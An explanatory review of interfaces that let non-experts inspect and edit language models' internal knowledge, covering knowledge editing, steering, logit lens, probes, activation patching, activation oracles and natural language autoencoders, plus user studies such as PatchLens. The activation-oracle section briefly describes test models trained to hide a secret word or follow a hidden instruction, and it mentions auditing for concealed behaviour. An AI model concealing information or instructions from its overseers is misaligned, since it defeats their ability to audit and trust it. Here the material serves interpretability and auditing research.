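# Can non-experts inspect and edit what a language model knows through direct-manipulation interfaces?

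## What direct manipulation means, and where a model's knowledge sits

Direct manipulation is a style of computer interface that keeps the things a person is working on visible on screen and lets the person change them with quick, small, reversible actions whose results appear at once. An example is dragging a file into a folder instead of typing a command to move it. Most people use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by typing a request and reading the reply.

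Some research tools instead show part of what happens inside a model while it processes a text, and let the user alter it with a click or a slider. If such tools worked for non-experts, meaning people without training in machine learning, someone who found an outdated fact in a model could look it up and correct it without asking the company that built the model. Whether that is realistic depends largely on what form a model's knowledge takes and who can access it.

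### From the steering wheel to the chatbot

The term "direct manipulation" comes from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. He wrote in *Direct manipulation* (1981) that this style would give beginners powerful facilities without a complex syntax to learn. He gave a fuller account in *Direct Manipulation* (1983), which lists the properties that such systems share. The object of interest stays on display, and the user acts on it physically or presses labelled buttons instead of composing commands. Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effects are visible immediately. Beginners can start with a few operations and learn the rest as they go.

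Shneiderman's favourite example was driving a car. The driver turns the wheel left, the car goes left, and the driver can see from the changing view through the windshield how much further to turn. With typed commands, the driver would have to enter LEFT 30 DEGREES, then another command to find out where the car was pointing. Shneiderman valued reversibility partly because people worry less about mistakes they can easily undo.

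The 1983 article also lists problems, and these matter more for language models than for the word processors of the time. Users have to learn what an icon means, which can take as long as learning a word. In experiments Shneiderman cites, people given a detailed flowchart of a program understood and repaired the program no better than people who had only the code. A graphic display can also mislead users, who may grasp the analogy quickly but then draw wrong conclusions about what they can do with the system it represents.

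Four decades later, *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) applied direct manipulation to chatbot output. Its interface kept the text, code or drawing in a fixed place on screen. Users could select a word and type "synonym", drag a shape into the instruction instead of describing it, reuse an earlier instruction as a toolbar button, and undo. Twelve people did the same kinds of editing task with this interface and with a replica of ChatGPT, both running GPT-3.5 Turbo. With DirectGPT, they took about half as long per task (56 seconds on average, against 1 minute 57 seconds) and used about half as many prompts, which were 72% shorter. The gain was large for prose and images but smaller for code, where participants could already say precisely which line they meant.

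That result favors direct manipulation, but it comes from an old model and an unrepresentative group. All twelve participants had programmed before and had used ChatGPT, and Masson and colleagues say that less technical users might not do as well. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Ziegler, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 people somewhat closer to the general public, two thirds of them professional data journalists. They used a tool for building interactive maps that accepted both mouse actions and typed requests to GPT-5, and made only 6.14% of their edits by typing. The menus and sliders let them recognize the control they needed instead of having to work out how to describe the change. They typed mainly to repeat a tedious edit many times, or when they could not find the right control.

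In both studies, people edited a story, a drawing or a map, and the model that helped them did not change. Because they were editing the work itself, the interface could limit what each edit affected. When a DirectGPT user selected a phrase, the software prompted the model to rewrite only that phrase, then pasted the answer into the gap, so the rest of the text could not change. Nobody has an equivalent way to select a fact inside a model, and following a single sentence through a model helps show why.

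### One sentence, followed through a model

A language model's basic operation is to supply the next word of a text. Saying that a model knows where the Eiffel Tower is means, roughly, that it reliably completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and gives the matching answer when someone words the question differently.

The model first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The" is normally one token; a rarer word like "Eiffel" may take two or more. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and these lists then pass through a stack of processing steps called layers. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* describes what happens in each layer, and *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard account: an attention step lets each position fetch information from earlier positions in the sentence, and a feedforward step then works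 on each position separately. The list of numbers at one position and one layer is an activation. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the activation at position i after layer l, a is what the attention step adds, and m is what the feedforward step adds. So each layer adds something to what was there before. The open model LLaMA 3.1 8B has 32 layers. If each of the eight words in the Eiffel Tower sentence were a single token, reading the sentence would produce 256 activations, each of them a long list of numbers with no labels attached.

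Information in these models flows only forwards along the sentence, so at the position of "Tower" the model has no access to the words "city of". Whatever it computes there about the tower has to be usable for any question that follows, and the model retrieves the part it needs at later positions, above all the final "of". After the last layer, the model compares the activation at "of" with the stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The score for token v is e(v) · h + b(v), where h is the final activation, e(v) is the stored list for that token, and b(v) is a fixed adjustment. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), which uses almost the same sentence, describes the activation as lining up strongly with the direction for "Paris". That token therefore gets a high score, and the model writes it.

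The weights are the numbers that determine what attention fetches, what the feedforward step adds, and how the final scoring works. Training sets them, and they then stay the same across conversations unless someone edits them. The model computes new activations for every text. "Paris" is therefore present in the weights as a lasting tendency to produce it whenever the tower's location comes up, and in the activations as a temporary trace while the model processes this sentence.

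### Three places to make a change

Suppose someone wants the model to answer "Rome".

People can change a model's weights. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) did this to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using a knowledge-editing method that adjusts the weights of several layers at once. The edit changed the model's top answer from Paris to Rome. Everyone who uses that copy of the model gets the new answer in every conversation until someone restores the old weights, while other copies still answer Paris.

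Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged and adds a chosen direction to its activations while it writes. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) puts steering behind sliders in a writing tool. Dragging a slider for warmth, for example, pushes the activations one way or the other, and the model writes the draft again. Returning the slider to zero restores the model's ordinary behaviour. The sliders control style, which is easier to steer than a single fact.

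People can also change the text that the model receives, for example by putting "In this story the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" in front of the question. This changes the activations but not the model itself, and it affects only conversations that include the sentence. A company's standing instructions to its chatbot (the system prompt), documents fetched from a database, and a chatbot's saved memory of its user all work this way.

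What a person can inspect or edit depends mostly on whether the developer has published the model's weights for download. A model with published weights is called open-weight. Otherwise, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and people can use the model only through a website or a programming interface.

| Place of the change | Reach of the change | Open-weight model | Hosted chatbot |
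|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every user of that copy, until someone restores them | Anyone who can download and run the model | The provider, unless it opens a control to others |
| Activations | Text written while steering is on | Anyone who can download and run the model | The provider, unless it opens a control to others |
| Text given to the model | Conversations that contain the text | Whoever runs the copy, and its users through their messages | Users, for their own messages and saved notes; the deploying business and the provider, for standing instructions and documents |

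The hardware needed for the open-weight column is accessible if the model is small. Mallavarapu and Gu ran a model of about four billion weights on a single graphics processor rented through Google's Colab service, and Friedman and Song needed one 48-gigabyte card. The necessary skill is harder to find than the hardware. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that people can inspect an open model's internals but have difficulty using what they find because the networks are so complicated. It adds that outsiders can only query the most powerful models.

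A business that deploys another company's hosted model usually has the prompts, system prompts, logs and document stores, but not the weights, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). Professional safety evaluators often have the same access or less. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that developers often restrict evaluators to sending queries and reading outputs. This is called black-box access, and the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most third-party evaluations. Providers limit access partly by choice. Charnock and colleagues note that a provider can let outsiders use some tools for examining internals through a programming interface without handing over the weights. A provider could presumably add a slider to such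 an interface. Without one, the user of a hosted chatbot can edit only text.

### Why a fact has no icon

A file on a desktop has an icon, and deleting the icon deletes the file. A circle in a vector drawing has its own few lines of code, so DirectGPT could attach an identifier to each shape and let people point at it. An interface for editing what a model knows needs something equivalent to the icon, and for a while it seemed that one might exist.

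Meng and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-2 XL, on 1,000 factual statements. They scrambled the model's input for the subject's name, then restored single activations to see which ones brought the correct answer back. Scrambling lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one activation, in layer 15 at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. They concluded that the feedforward steps of the middle layers store facts about a subject, and that a person can edit those facts there directly. If they are right, a tool could draw a box at the right layer and label it "Eiffel Tower: Paris".

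Later work has made it harder to draw a box around a fact's location. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers a model needs to recall a fact. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they replaced the activations for Merkel's name at chosen layers with those for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it could do without those layers. No single layer was enough to recall a fact; over 2,000 prompts per model, the shortest sequence their search found averaged about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial lookup, and often skipped layers. For about 80% of the facts, a second, deeper sequence also produced the same answer. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether models normally use these backup sequences, so the redundancy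 may matter less in practice than the 80% figure suggests. But their search was quick and could easily have missed other sequences, so there may also be more redundancy than they found.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Some layers matter much more than others, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) uses the phrase "distributed but partially localizable". Partial localisation is awkward to display, because a box around one layer would leave out most of what the recall depends on, while including everything involved would also capture components that serve thousands of other facts.

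Displaying concepts instead of layers is easier to read but still does not give the user a single object to manipulate. Friedman and Song used a second network to break a model's computation down into features, which are directions in the activations that each appear to represent one recognisable concept. They compared the features active before and after the move from Paris to Rome. As expected, a feature that responds to the Louvre disappeared and one that responds to "in Rome, Italy" appeared. But features for Caesar and the legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes also appeared, and one for the French Revolution disappeared. Turning any one feature up or down rarely changed the answer, because the model spreads a concept over several features. A user who switches off a tile marked "Paris" may well find that the model still outputs "Paris".

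### What an interface has to provide

To edit a model, non-experts first need a readable display. Activations are unlabelled numbers, so some method has to translate them into words or pictures. An early example is the logit lens, which shows the words that already score highest at a middle layer. The translation also has to be accurate. A wrong one has the same problem as Shneiderman's misleading graphic, and non-experts have no independent way to notice the error.

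The controls must also have the effects their labels describe. DimSteer's software finds the main ways in which a language model's drafts vary, and the model then names the sliders. Mallavarapu and Gu call each slider an "interface hypothesis" because its name may be wrong or it may change two qualities at once, so the tool shows sample text from each end of the scale. A factual edit must meet a stricter test. A control labelled "move the Eiffel Tower to Rome" works only if the model answers Rome however the user phrases the question. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lists this requirement, called generality, among the standard criteria for a good edit.

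An edit's side effects have to stay small. *KnowledgeDebugger* states that only the target fact should change and that the model's overall quality should not suffer. DirectGPT could keep the rest of a paragraph unchanged by pasting the new words into a gap. Edits to weights or activations can't be confined this way, because the same numbers contribute to many other answers. The best anyone can do is choose a careful method and then measure what else changed.

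Finally, the user needs a way to check the result and undo it. DimSteer highlights the words that differ from the original draft and has a reset button, which is adequate when the result is one page of text. An edit to the weights can alter answers to questions the user has not thought to ask, so checking it takes a set of test questions, including some that seem unrelated to the edit. The display may also be less helpful after the edit than before. In Friedman and Song's experiments, a measure of how well the features accounted for the model's computation fell by about 0.3 on the edited fact and hardly moved on neighbouring ones, so the display got worse for the fact the user would want to inspect. The user can undo a change to the text by deleting a sentence, and undo steering by returning a slider to zero, but undoing a change to the weights requires the original file or an exact record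 of what the edit added.

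## How a model's internal state is turned into readable displays

One method for making a model's internal state readable uses only the model's answers, while the others need its activations. The methods also fail in different ways, so a person reading a display needs to know what kind of mistake to expect.

### Comparing answers to many versions of a question

The simplest display uses only the model's outputs, not its activations. *KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) compares a model's answers to many similar prompts. It works with BERT and its relatives, an older family of models trained to fill in missing words. The user types a sentence with a blank, such as "One effect of exercising is feeling _", into the left column of a grid, and can list alternatives to "exercising" in the right column. The software runs every version through the model, collects as many of the most probable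 words as the user wants, and groups them by meaning.

The results appear in three linked views. A heat map has one column per prompt and one row per group of words, so a word that only one prompt produces stands out. A second view lists the words under each prompt and lines up every occurrence of a selected word. The third is a scatter plot that places words near the prompts that produced them. BERT gave "better" a probability of about 30% in the exercise sentence, and gave "pregnant" about 21% in "You could be sick because you are _".

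This display shows what the model answers, but not how it arrives at the answer. The answers also depend on how a prompt is worded, and Coscia and Endert show many prompts at once partly because single prompts can produce contradictory predictions. They cite earlier work that treats fill-in-the-blank tests as a lower bound on what a model contains, so a missing answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact. The clustering software gives the groups labels such as "condition", which a user could easily mistake for the model's own categories. Six academic language-processing researchers and engineers evaluated the tool and found associations they had not expected, including cultural and religious ones that skewed the predictions. Their success is only weak evidence of how non-experts would do.

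### Reading a half-finished computation

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer. This step compares the activation with each token's stored list of numbers. The result estimates what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose stored lists are (1, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "the". Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the scores:

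- Paris: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3
- Rome: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2
- the: 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u))

where s(v) is the score of token v and the sum runs over all the tokens. The three exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so Paris gets about 67%, Rome 24% and "the" 9%. A real model does the same with thousands of numbers per activation and a far larger vocabulary.

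The usual display is a grid with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the highest-scoring token and is often coloured by that token's probability. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) that uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third in the cell for "Tower" at layer 20.

Later layers can overwrite what that cell shows, although a user might read it as what the model believes at layer 20. If the next layer added (1, −2) to the toy activation, the result would be (3, −1). The scores would become 2 for Paris, 3 for Rome and −1 for "the", and Rome would have 72% of the probability. Anyone who had looked only at the earlier column would have expected Paris. Lincroft and colleagues add that early layers often produce words that seem unrelated, and that information the model relies on later may never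 reach the top of the ranking. Names are also hard to display. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so no single cell can show the whole word.

Researchers are still improving this kind of readout. The Jacobian lens uses a table of how strongly small changes in an activation affect later results, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a table to each cluster and largely discards the clusters that give poor readouts. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. They present the work as preliminary, but anyone can try a demo on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals.

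### Reading one property with a probe

A probe answers one fixed question about an activation, such as whether the user of a chatbot seems to be an adult. To build one, researchers run texts with known answers through the model, save the activations and fit a simple classifier to them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a probe as a linear decoder, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fits a new one for each property it tests. For a yes-or-no property the calculation is typically

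p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

where h is the activation, and the fitting process chooses the list of numbers w and the constant c. If w were (1, −1) and c were 0, the toy activation (2, 1) would give a sum of 1 and a probability of 73%. On screen, this can be a single gauge labelled "adult: 73%". Some dashboards also let users push on the direction that a probe has found, which turns the gauge into a control.

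The gauge is easy to read, but it can mislead users in two ways they can't see from the gauge itself. Its label can easily be wrong. For example, if the adults in the training texts wrote longer messages than the children, the probe may have learned to measure message length instead of age. The probe also returns a number for any activation, including one from a recipe or computer code, where an age estimate makes no sense.

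### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in an activation, not that the model uses it. Suppose the toy activation had a third number that was 1 whenever the sentence began with a capital letter, and that neither the later layers nor the final scoring used it. A probe could read that number perfectly, but changing it would not affect any answer. An editing control attached to unused information like this would have no effect. The logit lens has the same limit as a probe, because it also reads an activation without changing anything.

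Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation by replacing that activation and checking how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" normally leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The software runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt to record the normal answer. Finally, it runs the Colosseum prompt again and replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to affect the answer.

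Researchers usually repeat this at many layers and plot how the answer changes. In PatchLens, a tool Lincroft and colleagues designed for non-experts, the user drags a cell from one of two logit-lens grids onto the other. Dragging the layer-20 cell at "Tower" changes the answer about the Colosseum to "Paris", a result that would be hard to predict from the cell's readout, which ranks "France" above "Paris".

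A successful patch is easy to over-interpret. The activation at the last position after the last layer alone determines the next word, so copying it always transfers the answer but doesn't show where the model recalled the fact. A patch at an earlier point copies everything in the activation, so the answer might change because the patch carried over the tower's city, its country or just its name.

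An unsuccessful patch is no easier to interpret than a successful one. The information may have been at another position, or the model may have had a second way to reach the answer, like the backup sequences that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts. Researchers therefore test many layers, positions and pairs of prompts before drawing a conclusion, whereas a person who drags one cell has run only one such test. Patching also does not change the model's weights, so the model will again place the Colosseum in Rome on the next run without the patch.

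### Asking a second model about the activations

Since 2025, researchers have made rapid progress on tools that describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model further trained to answer questions about activations. A person can ask it "What is the assistant's tone?" and get an answer in ordinary English, so it seems to be the most suitable display for non-experts.

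Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt that contains the question and a row of placeholder symbols. At an early layer, the software adds one saved activation at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation, v is the saved one, and the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The formula rescales v to the length of h but keeps v's direction, so the added numbers are a size the oracle can handle. The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

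Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the saved activations. The correct answers all came from the texts, so the interesting test was whether an oracle could report something that wasn't in any text it had access to.

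In one test, researchers used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. On models that followed a hidden instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. The researchers also trained models on invented biographies, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. It correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The models trained on the biographies got over 80% right when researchers asked them open questions directly. Asking the model is therefore probably the better first step for finding out what it will answer about a fact, while an oracle is more useful when the model might be hiding something.

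In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) repeated the secret-word test with four oracles, using 6,000 samples for each. They compared free answers with a choice among 20 candidate words, where random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Model that the oracle reads | Correct, free answer | Correct, choice of 20 words |
|---|---|---|
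| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Most wrong free answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracle instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, although in many of these cases it picked the right word when given the list. An interface could therefore offer a menu of answers in place of a text box. However, someone would have to know the possible answers beforehand, and a person looking for an unknown problem does not know them.

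The oracles' stated confidence did not help identify correct answers. When Torrielli and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, the Gemma-2-9B oracle answered "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the most common answer appeared (the agreement rate) worked much better. In one example with the hidden word "blue", stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while the agreement rate was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. A display for non-experts could show the agreement rate and leave out the stated confidence.

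A correct answer may also reveal little beyond the text, because an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, as a person reading the conversation could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) therefore recommends tests that would be hard for someone who had only the text. If an oracle does not mention a concept such as deception, the concept may still be present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots for particular concepts and distinguishes a concept's presence in an activation from an oracle's ability to put it into words.

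### Descriptions that a program can turn back into activations

An oracle needs a question, and a question can suggest its own answer. Natural language autoencoders work without one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

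‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R is the reconstructor. They report success on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. An initial round of training on text summaries typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have helped explain real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

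They also found that the descriptions make false claims at a substantial rate. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The general theme is right more often than the details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. Users can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is "thinking", which are the ones people would most want to use.

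The training goal is part of the problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. A closely related system by Chalnev, discussed in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), provides some evidence for this. Its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer can invent things more easily than a probe can, though it may also pick up information that a probe's weighted sum would miss.

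The researchers' best evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses comes from editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that it normally ended with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they scaled this difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is close to direct manipulation of a model's internal state, since the user edits a readable sentence and the software calculates the change to the activation. But it succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled.

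Newer training methods reduce the false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reward a description for fitting the whole range of activations it could refer to instead of one best guess. This slowed the growth of invented claims during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had another language model reward true claims and penalise false ones in a short final phase of training. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. Further training also made the tool worse at some auditing tasks even while its reconstructions kept improving.

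Bazzani and Mossing found that the descriptions can reveal things a model does not report. Qwen3-8B guessed an author's age group or native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, under almost every wording of the question. It is more doubtful that the descriptions show what drives a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a comparison in which several activation-reading methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change what the model did.

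The computation required limits who can use these tools and how much text they can cover. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Anthropic nevertheless uses natural language autoencoders when it audits models before release. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, while fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, but does not yet consider the translations reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's researchers can check a suspicious description with other interpretability tools or search the training data for its cause. Neuronpedia lets the public generate descriptions for some open-weight models, but a non-expert there can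 do little more than compare a description with the text and try another prompt.

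## What non-experts learn from looking inside a model

A readable, accurate display can still teach its user very little. Users may learn to operate a tool without understanding the model any better, and those who do understand it better may still accept its wrong answers. A result on one of these outcomes is therefore not evidence of the others.

### A workshop with thirteen philosophy students

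Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students at a summer school on AI. None had a background in machine-learning research, though one had some training in computer science. The students used the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B, first in a tutorial and then on a question of their own. They had no graphical interface yet, so they had to run pieces of Python code.

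Ten students completed the exercise, and nine found signs of interesting behaviour. One tested whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, using a prompt that paired man with woman, king with queen and actor with actress, then left the partner of "pilot" blank. Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

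The student did not know how to use this to "draw firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior". Doing so would have meant trying many occupations and wordings, deciding beforehand what would count as a stereotype, and comparing the results. Another student produced many variations but then had too many graphs to read. Both students could run the tool but lacked a way to design an experiment around it. A person who edits a fact has the same problem, because one correct answer does not show that the edit worked in general.

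The workshop left some students more confident that they could explain how a model writes text and others less so. Those who lost confidence had started out the most confident, and one wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations. That is plausible, but they had only surveys and field notes, which can't distinguish a correction from confusion. Several students also declined to judge the method itself, or said they trusted it because of their conversations with the workshop leaders, which someone using such a tool at home wouldn't have.

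### Operating PatchLens

PatchLens let users work with a mouse on a grid of words instead of with code. Nine philosophy students from a later summer school rated the first version, which scored only 51.9 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey. Lincroft and colleagues then added more guidance and ran a larger experiment with members of the public.

The researchers recruited 61 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. None had a formal background in AI, although 52 used generative AI at least several times a week, and all had at least a moderate interest in how it works, which was a requirement for taking part. The researchers randomly assigned 32 of them to use PatchLens, where they could drag activations between prompts in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion weights. The other 29 used Transformer Explainer,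 an interactive diagram of how GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, predicts the next token in a text. Each session took about an hour, including the surveys.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions right, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Topics on which self-ratings exceeded accuracy | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
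| People who wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who mentioned trouble with the controls | 34% | 10% |
| People who mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |

PatchLens scored 59.1 for usability, below the usual benchmark of 68, and Transformer Explainer also fell short. One participant who had spent a long time dragging wrote, "I don't think I got it to work". Lincroft and colleagues recorded which prompts people ran, but did not score whether people set up a patch correctly or drew the right conclusion from it. Their experiment therefore shows that non-experts can get something out of an hour with such a tool, but not that they can use it well.

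The two groups differed most clearly in what they tried. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. This is partly because PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. Nine of the 29 Transformer Explainer users never ran a prompt.

PatchLens users also borrowed heavily from the tutorial. In one exercise, the user claims to have named a favourite colour earlier and leaves the model to fill it in. The model can only guess, because it has no access to anything outside the text it receives. A participant then tried "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Another changed an exercise with false arithmetic into a false statement about what cats are made of. These were small but real experiments, in which the participants kept the form of a test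 and changed its content. The philosophy students' difficulties suggest that many could not have invented a suitable test for a question the tutorial didn't cover.

Of the four ratings of the experience, only mental demand differed clearly between the groups. Lower demand is good in a tool, but a lesson can also feel easier because it teaches less. PatchLens teaches the terms "token" and "next-token prediction" and avoids nearly all other technical vocabulary, while Transformer Explainer introduces embeddings, attention heads and sampling settings.

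Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens moved the difficulty from the material to the interface. The written comments only partly support this. PatchLens users complained far less about jargon, but 38% had trouble working out what the rows, cells or values on screen meant, compared with 24% of the other group. Knowing what a cell stands for is part of understanding the model, so that trouble is hard to attribute to the interface alone. The percentages are also rough, because the two researchers who sorted the comments often disagreed before settling on a final version.

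### Understanding the model

PatchLens users answered an average of 1.22 fewer knowledge questions correctly than Transformer Explainer users. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, ran from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment did not establish that either tool taught more. But most of the interval favours Transformer Explainer, and it excludes an advantage for PatchLens of more than about a third of a question.

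Other features of the experiment complicate the comparison. The Transformer Explainer group was more interested in AI from the start. One question also used the word "weights" in three of its four answers, including the correct one, and only Transformer Explainer teaches that term. Without that question, the gap falls to 0.91. Guessing would give about three right answers out of 13, so both groups clearly knew some of the material. But nobody took the test before using the tools, and most participants used AI regularly, so they may have known much of it already.

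The content of the questions matters even more, because Lincroft and colleagues tested only what either tool could teach. They asked, for example, whether a model writes one token at a time, how a chatbot's "memory" of past conversations reaches the model, and whether a chatbot that writes "99% sure" has calculated that figure. They did not ask what a word at layer 20 means or what a successful patch proves. If dragging activations helped people better understand a model's internal state, this test would have missed it.

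Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared Transformer Explainer with a blog post and a video series on the same content, in a study of 90 people split into three groups. The Transformer Explainer group answered 73.3% of seven quiz questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. They also rated their understanding higher than the blog readers did, though not higher than the video viewers did.

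The quiz covered the parts of a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots. One question was about what the query, key and value do, three lists of numbers that the attention step computes. A person can answer that correctly without being able to tell whether a particular reply is true. The participants had rated themselves as knowing little about generative AI, but 30% came from computer science or information technology, so not all of them were strictly lay people. Cho and colleagues had dropped 38 of the original 128 people for signs of inattention or too little time with the material, so the result applies to motivated learners.

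Another large experiment, *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), found no such benefit for language models. It tested 605 US adults and did not screen out people trained in machine learning. It assigned each person one of four topics and gave them an interactive tutorial, the same material as a PDF, or no tutorial. The tutorial on language models let people hide a word in a sentence, see the model's candidates for the gap, and edit the surrounding words to see how the candidates changed.

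People who used the interactive tutorials improved on fairness, diversity and data representation, but performance on language models declined in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp because they work with probabilities, while Lincroft and colleagues suspect the problem was that the tutorial showed the model's outputs instead of its internal state. Neither explanation accounts for the decline among people who had no tutorial. The questions after the tutorial differed from the ones before it, so the second set may have been harder.

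The test also asked people to spot risks in descriptions of real AI incidents and to choose remedies. Someone could learn a lot about how a model fills a gap in a sentence without getting better at either task. After adjusting for people's earlier scores, Zhao and colleagues found that scores across all four topics combined were not significantly higher after the interactive tutorials than after the PDF or no tutorial. Interactivity may help with some subjects, but these results give little reason to expect that it helps by itself.

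### Confidence and misread displays

Zhao and colleagues also asked people to rate their own AI literacy. In the group that used the interactive tutorial on language models, the average rating rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, while test performance fell. The PDF readers' ratings also rose.

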